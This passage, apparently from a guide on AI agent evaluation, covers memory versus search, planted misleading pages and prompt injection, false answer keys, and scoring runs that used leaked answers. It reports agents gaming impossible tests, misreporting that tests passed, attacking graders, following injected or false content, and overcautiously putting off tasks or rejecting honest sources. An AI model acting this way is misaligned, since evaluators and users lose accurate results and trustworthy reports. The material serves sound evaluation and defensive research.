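The agent scores 2% with neither search nor memory. Search alone adds 43 points and memory alone adds 38. With both, the agent scores 75%, which is 8 points below 2 + 43 + 38 = 83%. This is because the agent could answer some questions either way, and each correct answer counts only once.

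Memory and search can also help each other. If they worked independently, the agent would fail an old question only when both failed. That would happen in about 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of cases, giving a score of 67%. The agent scored 75%, which suggests that it needed both on some questions, perhaps because a partly remembered fact led to a useful query.

The split of the 73 points between 2% and 75% into memory and search depends on which is added first. Adding search first gives search 43 points and memory 30, while adding memory first gives memory 38 and search 35. An evaluator could average the two orders, which gives search 39 and memory 34, but that is only a convention. The four original scores are more useful, particularly the 45% with search alone, which estimates how the agent would do on questions whose answers it can't know from memory.

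### When an agent checks a remembered answer

An agent asked to identify a botanist from a set of clues may think of the name at once, then open a biography and confirm every clue. Historians often work this way, and the answer is better supported than a guess, but the agent didn't find the name by searching.

In runs on BrowseComp-Plus, *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model analyzed, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved documents. On BrowseComp, agents also finished many questions after very few searches, which they rarely did on questions about the new facts. Both patterns fit agents that check remembered answers, but the first also fits ordinary research, where it is sensible to propose a possible answer and test it.

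A stronger test removes all the documents that support the answer and leaves the near-matches. The agents' average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2% with search, and MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Scores should have stayed near the closed-book level if the agents had relied on memory and ignored the search results. The researchers conclude that agents use search to confirm their ideas and abandon correct ones when they find no support.

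The prompts may have contributed to this result. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a best guess, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed the second prompt might reasonably drop a correct name it couldn't confirm. Running both conditions with the same instruction about guessing would separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the misleading documents.

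Recalling an answer and then looking it up to confirm it can count as success if the score is meant to show that an agent gives correct, well-supported answers. To test whether the agent can find out something new, however, the evaluator needs questions whose answers the model doesn't know, because a transcript can't rule out that the model already knew the answer.

Reasoning from evidence is easier to isolate than reasoning during a search. An evaluator can ask about new facts and supply the documents, so that the agent cannot answer from memory and does not have to find the evidence itself. Including near-matches or leaving out one document would also test how the agent handles poor evidence. But an agent that searches decides what to look for partly from what it already knows about the subject, so no comparison can remove that knowledge without also impairing its ability to search.

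## Testing with misleading pages and planted answers

Pages written to influence readers can distort an agent's score. For example, a company might publish false reviews of its own product, and an agent that relies on them will give a wrong answer even if it searches and reasons well. Evaluators also plant such pages, either to learn how an agent handles them or to catch agents that copy answers.

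Planted content can contain false facts, instructions or a false answer key. Suppose an agent is trying to identify the botanist connected to the Madeira moss and the greenhouse lawsuit. A page with false facts might be a biography that credits another man with the moss. A prompt injection is text that instructs the agent to do something, such as stop searching and recommend a product. A false answer key looks like a copy of the test but lists a wrong name beside the question.

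False facts and prompt injections can make a capable agent fail, so a low score no longer shows a lack of skill. They can also lead a weak agent to the right answer. If an injected instruction always tells the agent to choose option C, an agent that obeys will be right on about a quarter of four-option questions. False articles also sometimes mention the truth to deny it. In an example from *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026), an article claims that a fine is $8.7 million and dismisses the true figure, $2.5 million, as a common mistake. An agent that had found nothing else could get the right number from that article.

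### Running each task with and without the planted page

The evaluator runs each task twice, once with a planted page and once without, and keeps everything else the same. This separates the agent's skill from its susceptibility to misleading pages. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for prompt injection, defines three measures that suit this design: the share of tasks the agent solves with no attack, the share it solves under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of attacked runs in which it does what the attacker wanted. For research tasks, the third measure is how often the agent follows the planted page, for example by submitting its false answer.

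Here are invented results for two agents on 100 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 80 | 50 |
| Success under attack | 48 | 48 |
| Followed the planted page | 30 | 4 |
| Saw the planted page | 90 | 12 |

Clean success measures how well each agent does the work when nobody interferes, and A is much better. Success under attack combines that skill with resistance to the planted page, so the two agents score 48 for different reasons. Both scores also come from an unusual situation in which every task has a planted page. If only one task in ten had one, A would solve about 77 tasks and B about 50.

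The number of runs in which an agent followed the page shows how often the page determined its answer. B saw and followed the page in far fewer runs than A. But both agents followed the page in a third of the runs in which they saw it, so B is no more sceptical than A and may just search less.

The evaluator should also compare the results task by task. Suppose A failed 34 tasks that it had solved in the clean run and solved 2 that it had failed. It followed the page in only 30 runs, so at least 4 of the 34 losses had another cause, such as chance or time wasted on the page. The method used earlier for reruns gives A's 32-point loss a 95% interval of about 22 to 42 points. If B lost 5 tasks and gained 3, its 2-point loss could easily be due to chance.

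Some of the chance variation is avoidable. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reuses the model's saved responses until a planted page first appears, so both runs are identical up to that point.

### One false article among thousands

Shah and Ozgur used the paired design on 587 questions about invented worlds, so models could not answer from memory. The worlds contained 15,476 articles on 77 websites. In the attacked runs, they put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results and left all the true articles available. Each model attempted every question ten times in each condition.

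| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the false article | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 47 | 28% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 32 | 35% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 31 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 23 | 14% |

GPT-5 lost the most points, but GPT-4o lost the largest share of its correct answers. A ranking by points lost favors weak models because they have fewer points to lose. The smaller o4-mini lost only 0.3 points, but it had answered almost nothing correctly in the clean runs, so its result doesn't show whether it is resistant.

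People using the same search tool could still answer the questions, getting 98% of a sample of 50 right in clean runs and 93% with the false article. The agents barely changed how they worked when the sources disagreed. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question in clean runs and 6.61 with the false article. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Shah and Ozgur gave them all the same plain prompt, so the size of the drop may not apply to newer agents.

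### False facts compared with hidden instructions

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 cases. Each case adds one unreliable website to the real results of the agent's first search. The cases cover five risks, including misinformation and prompt injection. A language model judges whether the final answer has the harmful effect the case describes.

When the harness ran a single search and gave the model the results, misinformation succeeded in 72.9% of runs on average and prompt injection in 55.3%. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5% of these single-search runs, compared with 77.8% when it could choose its own searches and 57.4% with a harness built for longer research. Much of that improvement came from searching more. When the researchers made GPT-4.1-mini use nine searches in both of the latter harnesses, it failed in 37% of runs with the simpler one and 46% with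 the one built for longer research.

These percentages don't estimate how often agents go wrong on the real web. To make sure that each planted site could cause harm, Dong, Guo and colleagues kept a case only if the small model Qwen3-8B gave the harmful answer with the site and a safe one without it. This filter removes cases in which nothing could have gone wrong, but also cases that even a weak model handled well.

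Newer models seem to resist hidden instructions better than false evidence. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), instructions hidden in a page changed the recommendations of 13 models in 0.3% of cases on average, while a set of false sources that cited one another changed them in 37.2%. The false sources filled three planted results and the hidden instructions only one, so the type of content doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, a test that includes only prompt injection could make an agent look much safer than it is.

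### Counting only the agents that saw the page

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on 120 shopping questions. The planted pages promoted brands that don't exist. The researchers presented the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, and with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. They ran every question without the planted pages and with each version of the claim, and counted an agent as fooled only if it had seen the fake brand and then recommended it.

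They also repeated the test with a prompt that warned agents about unreliable pages. For each of three agents, the table gives the share of exposed runs in which the agent was fooled.

| Agent | Prompt | Bare claim | Guide or review | Apparent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Warning | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
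| GPT-5.6 Sol | Warning | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Standard | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Warning | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

The warning helped Kimi K3 a lot but hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages are consistent with about 60 exposed runs per cell, which would put the margin of error for each at around 12 points, so most differences between neighboring cells could be due to chance. The trend across all ten agents is better evidence. With the warning, the bare claim fooled agents in 28.6% of exposed runs, and the version with apparent evidence fooled them in 38.6%.

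The warning also led agents to look for independent evidence about the brand and open a new page in about 17% of exposed runs, up from 2%. This took an average of 1.8 extra tool calls per question.

### Resistance that costs too much

An agent can avoid every trap by refusing to act, so evaluators should report clean success alongside the other two figures. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an injected instruction under the default prompt. But in the transcripts, it often put off financial tasks whose instructions lacked detail, so some of its apparent resistance was inaction.

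Defensive software can also make an agent worse at clean tasks, meaning those without attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter stopped every standard attack on DeepSeek V4 Pro but cut its success rate on clean tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Such a large loss isn't inevitable. *CT0* (2026) compares two guards for an agent that, without a guard, completed 23 of 32 clean tasks and fell for 16 of 64 attacks. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but completed tasks to 13. The other cut successful attacks to 2 and left 22 tasks completed.

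Agents can also reject honest sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no false recommendations in 308 cases in the main test by Chen, Ren and colleagues. But in a separate test, it rejected a genuine software project in 8 of 10 clean runs.

### A unique false answer as a detector

A false answer key can reveal copying that a transcript reviewer might miss. The evaluator chooses a wrong answer that nobody would reach independently, such as an invented surname or an odd figure, and places it in the search results or a file. An agent that submits it has probably copied it. Shah and Ozgur's grader marks an answer as "misled" if it matches a known false claim, which distinguishes an agent that believed the $8.7 million figure from one that got the fine wrong for another reason.

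The clean runs show how often an agent gives the planted answer without seeing it. Suppose an agent submits the planted answer to 14 of 200 questions when the key is present. If it never gives those answers in clean runs, it copied in about 14 cases, or 7%. If the questions have four options and the agent picks the planted wrong answer 9 times in clean runs, copying is needed to explain only about 5 of the 14.

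This count is likely to be lower than the number of times the agent would copy a true key, because an agent that compares a found answer with its own work may notice and reject a false one. Evaluators should keep these runs separate from those that produce the capability score, because the false key can make an agent fail a question it would otherwise have solved.

Planted shortcuts work similarly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds them to 89 command-line tasks in a way that lets software detect their use without a judge interpreting the transcript. *BAITBENCH* (2026) has agents build predictive models from tables of data and plants a shortcut in the public data but not in the held-out data. A model with 95% accuracy on the public data and 70% on the held-out data probably relies on the shortcut. Models often do somewhat worse on new data anyway, so the evaluator needs to know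 the usual gap without the shortcut.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) plants the false answer in the tests that grade a program. The researchers took coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the written task. In one puzzle, the program must count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions. The correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A second version of each task keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so no consistent program can pass both.

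For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task whose altered tests either one passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. The agents could read and edit the tests, but had instructions not to modify them and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with a single altered value, but only 2.9% of puzzles altered the same way. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it, or created objects that registered as equal to anything.

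Newer models still do this. In a scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a test file expected 9 when the correct answer was 0. Kimi K3 wrote a working program, added a line that returned 9 only for that test's input, and told its team that the tests passed.

A pass on an altered task is strong evidence that the agent put the tests ahead of the written task. It doesn't prove an intention to deceive, because programmers sometimes treat tests as the best guide to what the code should do. Pass rates also depend on the instructions. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% with the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. On SWE-bench, letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9%.

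The results are much weaker evidence about the unaltered tasks, because an agent that games an impossible test may have no need to game one that an honest solution can pass. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 ordinary tasks, and games the tests on 54% of those it can't solve. It would have solved about 57 honestly and gamed 23. But nothing shows that the 54% rate carries over from the altered tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, which doesn't fit the assumption that agents cheat mainly when a problem is too difficult.

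When the researchers hid the tests from agents, the pass rate on ImpossibleBench's altered tasks fell almost to zero. Ordinary SWE-bench runs also hide the tests, so a high pass rate on ImpossibleBench does little to justify discounting a SWE-bench score. It gives evaluators a stronger reason to read the transcripts from any benchmark that lets agents see its tests.

Other benchmarks give lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models exploited loopholes in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Its models and tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling such figures. The survey recommends reporting what the agent could inspect and whether the behavior continues once the loophole is closed.

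### Keeping planted pages realistic and private

Planted pages may look artificial, which can bias the results. A crude page is easy to dismiss, so agents may look more resistant than they are. In *SafeSearch*, GPT-4.1-mini, used as a filter, recognized 44.2% of the planted sites, mostly because their purpose was barely disguised. An agent that suspects a test may also be more careful than usual.

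Similarly, a low success rate for standard attacks is weak evidence of resistance. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed five benchmarks and found that all of them used template attacks not tailored to the particular tasks. In *AutoDojo*, the filter that stopped every standard attack let through 8.2% of attacks tailored to the tasks. Evaluators can vary how convincing the planted pages are, as Bi and colleagues did, and ask people to compare them with real ones.

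A planted page may also change the rest of the run. It takes a place in the search results, uses the agent's time and may make the agent suspicious of everything else. Even small changes can affect results. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) renamed one tool in AgentDojo so that it sounded more threatening. Clean success fell by about 5 points on tasks that needed the tool and rose by about 5 on tasks that didn't, though the researchers call this only suggestive. A third run with a harmless page in the same position would show how much of a drop comes from the false content.

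Planted pages must stay off the public web, where they could mislead real people, reach other evaluators' agents and enter training data. Bi and colleagues report that in March 2026 a television investigation published fake reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker, and several chatbots then recommended it. Evaluators can run the same kind of test safely by adding the fake page to search results on their own server, as *SafeSearch* does. They also need to remove the page afterwards. Bi and colleagues keep separate search indexes and stored pages for each condition, so a false page can't turn up in a clean run.

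### When the judge reads the planted text

A language model that grades a run may read the same false facts and instructions as the agent. Bi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score how useful each answer was, without telling it which pages were fake. Under the standard prompt, all ten agents scored higher with the planted pages than without them, possibly because the false pages supplied the specific claims that make a recommendation look helpful. *SafeSearch* found a smaller rise in rated helpfulness when agents could choose their own searches.

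An agent's own text can also sway a judge. In ImpossibleBench, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but an altered test passed only if the old names took priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and described this as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, the judge, accepted the explanation.

The safest grader for a short answer is a program that compares it with the stored answer, because the program never reads the page. If the task needs a judge, the evaluator can tell it which claims are false, as Shah and Ozgur do. The judge also needs a rule for distinguishing agents that only saw the planted text from agents that followed it. *LivePI* (2026) instructs its judge not to count an attack as successful just because the injected text appears in the transcript. When evaluators check a judge against labelled runs, some of those runs should contain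 text planted to influence the grade.

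## Scoring and reporting runs that used forbidden information

After people have checked a detector's findings, the evaluator has to decide how each flagged run affects the score. The evaluator can count the run as a success, count it as a failure, exclude it from the results, or remove the leak and run the task again.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 66, but reviewers find that it used leaked answers in 12 of those. When the evaluator reruns those 12 tasks without the leaks, the agent solves 7.

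| Treatment of the 12 runs | Score | What the evaluator assumes | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 66 of 100 = 66.0% | The agent would have solved all 12 without the leaks | Too high |
| Count as failures | 54 of 100 = 54.0% | It would have solved none of them | Too low |
| Discard | 54 of 88 = 61.4% | It would have done as well on them as on the other 88 | Too high if the 12 tasks were unusually hard, too low if they were easy |
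| Remove the leaks and rerun | 61 of 100 = 61.0% | Removing the leaks changed nothing else | Slightly too low if the evaluator reruns only successes |

The treatment of flagged runs can change which agent ranks higher. A second agent that solved 60 tasks with no flagged runs would score 6 points higher than the first if flagged runs count as failures, but lower under the other three treatments.

Discarding flagged runs assumes that the agent would have succeeded on those tasks at the same rate as on the rest. Gui's agents looked for existing fixes mostly on the hardest tasks. If that pattern is common, discarding removes hard tasks and raises the score. The evaluator also has to discard failed runs that used a leak. If the agent in the example had also found leaks in 4 of its failed runs, discarding all 16 flagged runs would leave 54 successes in 84 runs, or 64.3%. A reviewer who checked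 only the successful runs would miss those 4 and report 54 of 88, or 61.4%.

Counting flagged runs as failures gives a lower limit on the agent's unaided score only if the detector caught every leak. Rerunning comes closest to measuring that score, but if only successful runs are rerun, some may fail by chance and lower the result.

The right treatment also depends on what the score is for. If a client forbids copying, copied work is worthless to that client, so an agent that copies should fail. But if a permitted search happens to return the answer, the agent has done nothing wrong, and failing it would make it look less capable because of a flaw in the test. A rerun is fairer in that case. Evaluators should choose the treatment before they see the scores, or they may be tempted to pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

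### Two corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses two of these treatments on the same benchmark, BrowseComp. In March 2026, an improved detector found more unintended solutions among the model's answers to the benchmark's 1,266 questions. Anthropic published the old and new percentages, which readers can use to calculate the number of correct answers.

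In the single-agent test, the new detector flagged 3 more answers. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions:

1,063 / 1,266 = 83.97% became 1,060 / 1,266 = 83.73%.

In the multi-agent test, where one agent divides the work among several others, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic added the sources of the leaks to its blocklist and reran those questions, and 8 of the answers were still correct:

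1,099 / 1,266 = 86.81% became (1,099 − 11 + 8) / 1,266 = 86.57%.

Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each lost 3 correct answers. Those were all of the flagged answers in the single-agent test, but only 3 of 11 in the multi-agent test. The table shows the result each treatment would have given. The single-agent rerun result is an estimate that assumes the same success rate as the multi-agent rerun, 8 in 11.

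| Treatment | Single agent, 3 flagged | Multi-agent, 11 flagged | Multi-agent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 83.97% | 86.81% | 2.8 points |
| Count as failures | 83.73% (published) | 85.94% | 2.2 points |
| Discard | 83.93% | 86.69% | 2.8 points |
| Remove the leaks and rerun | About 83.90% | 86.57% (published) | About 2.7 points |

The multi-agent system leads by 2.8 points in the published scores. Counting the flagged answers as failures in both tests would reduce that lead to 2.2 points, so the mixed treatment slightly favors the multi-agent system. It leads under every treatment, and the choice of treatment changes its lead by less than one percentage point because so few answers were flagged.

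The 3 answers that changed in the rerun don't prove that the leaks had supplied the original answers, because an agent that normally solves 85% of such questions would fail at least 3 of 11 by chance about 22% of the time. The corrected multi-agent score may therefore be a little too low, though it could also be a little too high if the improved detector still missed some leaks.

Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration, so its chart of accuracy at different token limits combines one score from the new detector with others from the old one. This hardly matters because the correction was only 0.24 points, but it could have distorted the curve if the new detector had found many more leaks.

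On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic counted confirmed leaks as failures from the start. It blocked known sources in the search and page tools, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, and had people check the flagged ones. The improved detector later found 3 more cases among the 2,500 questions, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### Time horizons of 11, 71 and 270 hours

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the scoring of flagged runs can matter when they include the hardest tasks. The evaluation measured the model's 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take an expert two hours, not to how long the agent works.

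To estimate the horizon, METR has the agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length for a human and *h* is the 50% time horizon. A larger *β* means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. With *h* = 10 hours and *β* = 1, an agent would succeed on 91% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 33% of twenty-hour tasks.

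METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also published the results of the alternatives, in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

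The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. A simplified example shows how this can happen. An agent succeeds in 90% of runs on one-hour tasks. If flagged runs count as failures, it succeeds in 45% of runs on 16-hour tasks, and a curve through the two rates crosses 50% at about 13 hours. If flagged runs count as successes, the 16-hour rate is 75%, and the curve is much flatter and doesn't reach 50% until 256 hours, far beyond the length of any task in the test.

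METR had few long tasks to constrain the curve. Its suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and The Decoder reports that only five are 16 hours or longer. METR had flagged every attempt at several informative long tasks, so discarding the flagged runs left no data for them. The 71-hour estimate therefore depends heavily on extrapolation from shorter tasks.

METR considers none of the three values robust, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate is the most comparable with METR's other published results because it follows the same scoring rule. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness, so the rule lowered its estimate more than it lowered other models' estimates. If the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, 11.3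 hours understates its ability.

METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. METR has published newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

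These values don't measure the effect of forbidden information alone, because METR's definition of cheating covers any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, which is a leak in the sense used here. In another, it attacked the grading system, putting exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

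### What a failure should score

On a pass-or-fail task, a failure scores zero. If a task has a continuous score, the evaluator has to choose a number for a disqualified run.

OWE-Bench scores a run as zero if the agent deliberately cheated and the exploit reached the work it submitted for grading. Cole and colleagues found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%). Thirty of the 38 had already scored zero, so the rule changed only 8 scores. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and the rankings stayed the same.

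Six of the eight runs came from a task in which the agent had to write a program that turns engineering drawings into three-dimensional models. The agents' programs instead used the name of the part to select and return stored copies of the public examples, or pieces of them. In the other two runs, the agents kept notes outside the permitted workspace. Cole and colleagues couldn't tell how much those notes had helped, so scoring these runs zero may have denied credit for some honest work.

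The researchers counted an attempt only if the agent's commands showed its purpose, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Eleven borderline cases, such as running tests with an edited copy of a checking program, didn't count. They published these cases and the original scores of the disqualified runs, so readers can apply a stricter or looser rule.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model's performance on a benchmark, and forbids training it on the test questions. If a language-model judge finds that an agent broke this rule or submitted a different model, the run receives the original model's score.

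This rule and OWE-Bench's zero both treat a disqualified run as having made no progress, because OWE-Bench's leaderboard sets the starting solution's score to 0%.

If disqualified runs receive the starting score, they can score higher than honest runs, because honest training sometimes makes a model worse. In the March 2026 results, the agent using Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 7.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that the official scoring method now raises any result below the starting score to that score. A disqualified run therefore gets the same score as an honest run that made the model worse.

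Discarding the runs could have distorted PostTrainBench's results more. The judge flagged 12 of Claude Opus 4.6's 84 runs, 8 of them on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Opus 4.6 had only 12 runs on HumanEval, so if each flag refers to a different run, discarding the flagged runs would leave 4. At least 3 of those 4 would involve the same small model, SmolLM3-3B, because Opus 4.6 never broke the rules when training it.

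Some of the violations may have been accidental. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the questions of the BFCL benchmark, whose developers had put them in a file labelled "train". Giving these runs the starting score is correct, since they deserve no credit for training on the questions, but it leaves unclear whether the agent could have trained the model well on permitted data. Relabelling the file and rerunning the task would show this.

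### Automatic failure

If rule-breaking is rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators find the affected runs by hand after the test and discard them. If it affects many of a benchmark's tasks, CAISI suggests adding a language-model judge to the scoring system to automatically mark violations as failures.

The evaluator should decide once for each benchmark whether to discard flagged runs or count them as failures, and apply that rule to every model. Otherwise, flagged runs could be discarded for a model that rarely cheats but counted as failures for one that often cheats, and the two models' scores wouldn't be comparable.

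Automatic failure is practical for large tests, and an agent can't raise its score by ignoring the rules if the judge catches it. The main objection is that the judge's mistakes directly affect the score. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of honest successes. An agent that honestly solves 80% of tasks loses 1.6 points and one that honestly solves 30% loses 0.6, so the measured difference between them shrinks by one point.

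People can prevent most of these errors by checking each flag that would change a score. In OWE-Bench, language models read all 2,912 runs first, so people had to confirm only a few dozen findings. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may have flagged runs that broke no rules and missed some that did. An evaluator who can't check every flag should at least check a sample and publish the error rate.

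### What a report should state

Readers need enough detail to understand what the agent could look up and to recalculate the score if runs that used forbidden information were treated differently. CAISI recommends publishing the test configuration and the method of reviewing transcripts, even when the transcripts must stay private. NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to look for cheating and share what they find.

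Here is a specimen for an invented test of 400 research questions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model version, harness version and full prompt in the appendix; one attempt per question; limit of two hours and 100 searches |
| Access rules | The agent may search and read any page except copies of the benchmark and discussions of its answers. The prompt states this rule |
| Filters | The evaluator's search server blocks 38 listed sites and removes pages that share eight consecutive words with a question |
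| Snapshot date | 1 September 2026. The benchmark came out in March 2026, so the snapshot may contain copies |
| Detector | A text-overlap check and a language-model judge on every run; two people check each flag |
| Error rates before human checks | On labelled runs, the detector found 34 of 40 leaks (85%; 95% interval 70% to 94%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 160 clean runs |
| Flagged runs | 22 flagged and 20 confirmed, of which 17 had correct answers. A random check of 100 unflagged runs found no leaks |
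| Treatment | Rerun all 20 confirmed runs without the leaked pages; 12 answers correct. The evaluator chose this treatment before the test |
| Raw score | 264 of 400 = 66.0% |
| Corrected score | 259 of 400 = 64.8% (95% interval 60.1% to 69.4%, from sampling alone) |
| Other treatments | Confirmed runs as failures: 61.8%. Confirmed runs discarded: 65.0% |
| Transcripts | All transcripts for 40 randomly chosen questions are public. Approved researchers can request the rest |

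The corrected score replaces the 17 correct answers from flagged runs with the 12 from the reruns, which gives 264 − 17 + 12 = 259. The entry for flagged runs lists correct and incorrect answers separately, so a reader can also check the two alternatives, 247 of 400 and 247 of 380.

In the specimen, finding no leaks in 100 unflagged runs is consistent with missed leaks in up to about 3% of unflagged runs, or about 11 of the 378. If all 11 had correct answers that the agent couldn't have found unaided, the corrected score would drop by another 2.8 points, to 62.0%. That drop is larger than the correction, so the size of the random check matters as much as the number of flags.

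The report should state the time limit because it can change how long agents search and how well they score. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, its score rose by 14.3 points, even though most runs finished in under four hours.

A report should also name anyone who could block or change its conclusions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed this, said the review had not changed its conclusions, and advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

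Published scores need a dated record of corrections as well. Anthropic's changelog gives the old score, the new score, the reason and the treatment for each correction to a BrowseComp score, so a reader who cited the earlier result can see why it changed.

### Sharing transcripts without spreading the answers

Published transcripts let outsiders investigate problems that the evaluator missed. Outsiders investigated SWE-bench's git history loophole this way, which they could not have done from summary figures alone.

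A transcript of a successful run contains the question, the steps to the solution and the answer. If the transcript is on the open web, the next agent may find it, and later models may be trained on it. Deleting the final answer helps little, since the agent usually mentions it earlier in the transcript. Even the transcript of a failed run reveals the question and the sources the agent tried.

Public solutions can make a high score hard to interpret even after everyone knows about them, because the score may reflect skill or exposure to the solutions. About 15% of METR's tasks have public solutions. When METR left out those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7.2. METR attributes most of the difference to the model's strength at a particular kind of research engineering, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Skill and exposure are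 both plausible explanations, but METR can't test them by making the solutions private again.

An evaluator who follows CAISI's suggestion and shares only a representative subset should choose the tasks at random, because hand-picked ones could make the test look cleaner than it was. The evaluator should also stop using the chosen tasks in future tests or report their scores separately.

Publishing a subset of runs helps readers check the prompt, tools and network settings, which are the same in every run. It is less useful for finding rare leaks. If 10 of 1,000 runs contain leaks and the evaluator publishes 100 at random, there is about a 35% chance that none of the 10 will be among them. The evaluator can reduce this risk by letting a few outside reviewers read all the flagged runs and a sample of the others, under an agreement not to republish them. Readers then have to trust those reviewers,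 but the answers stay off the web.

Some benchmarks can publish more because their agents search a fixed snapshot of the web. Cole and colleagues released OWE-Bench's tasks and transcripts together. The snapshot predates the release, so neither can appear in search results for anyone who uses it, though a future model may still learn the solutions in training. If a benchmark's agents search the live web, publishing every transcript would create the kind of page that the access rules forbid, so it is better to publish a random subset and give private access to the rest.
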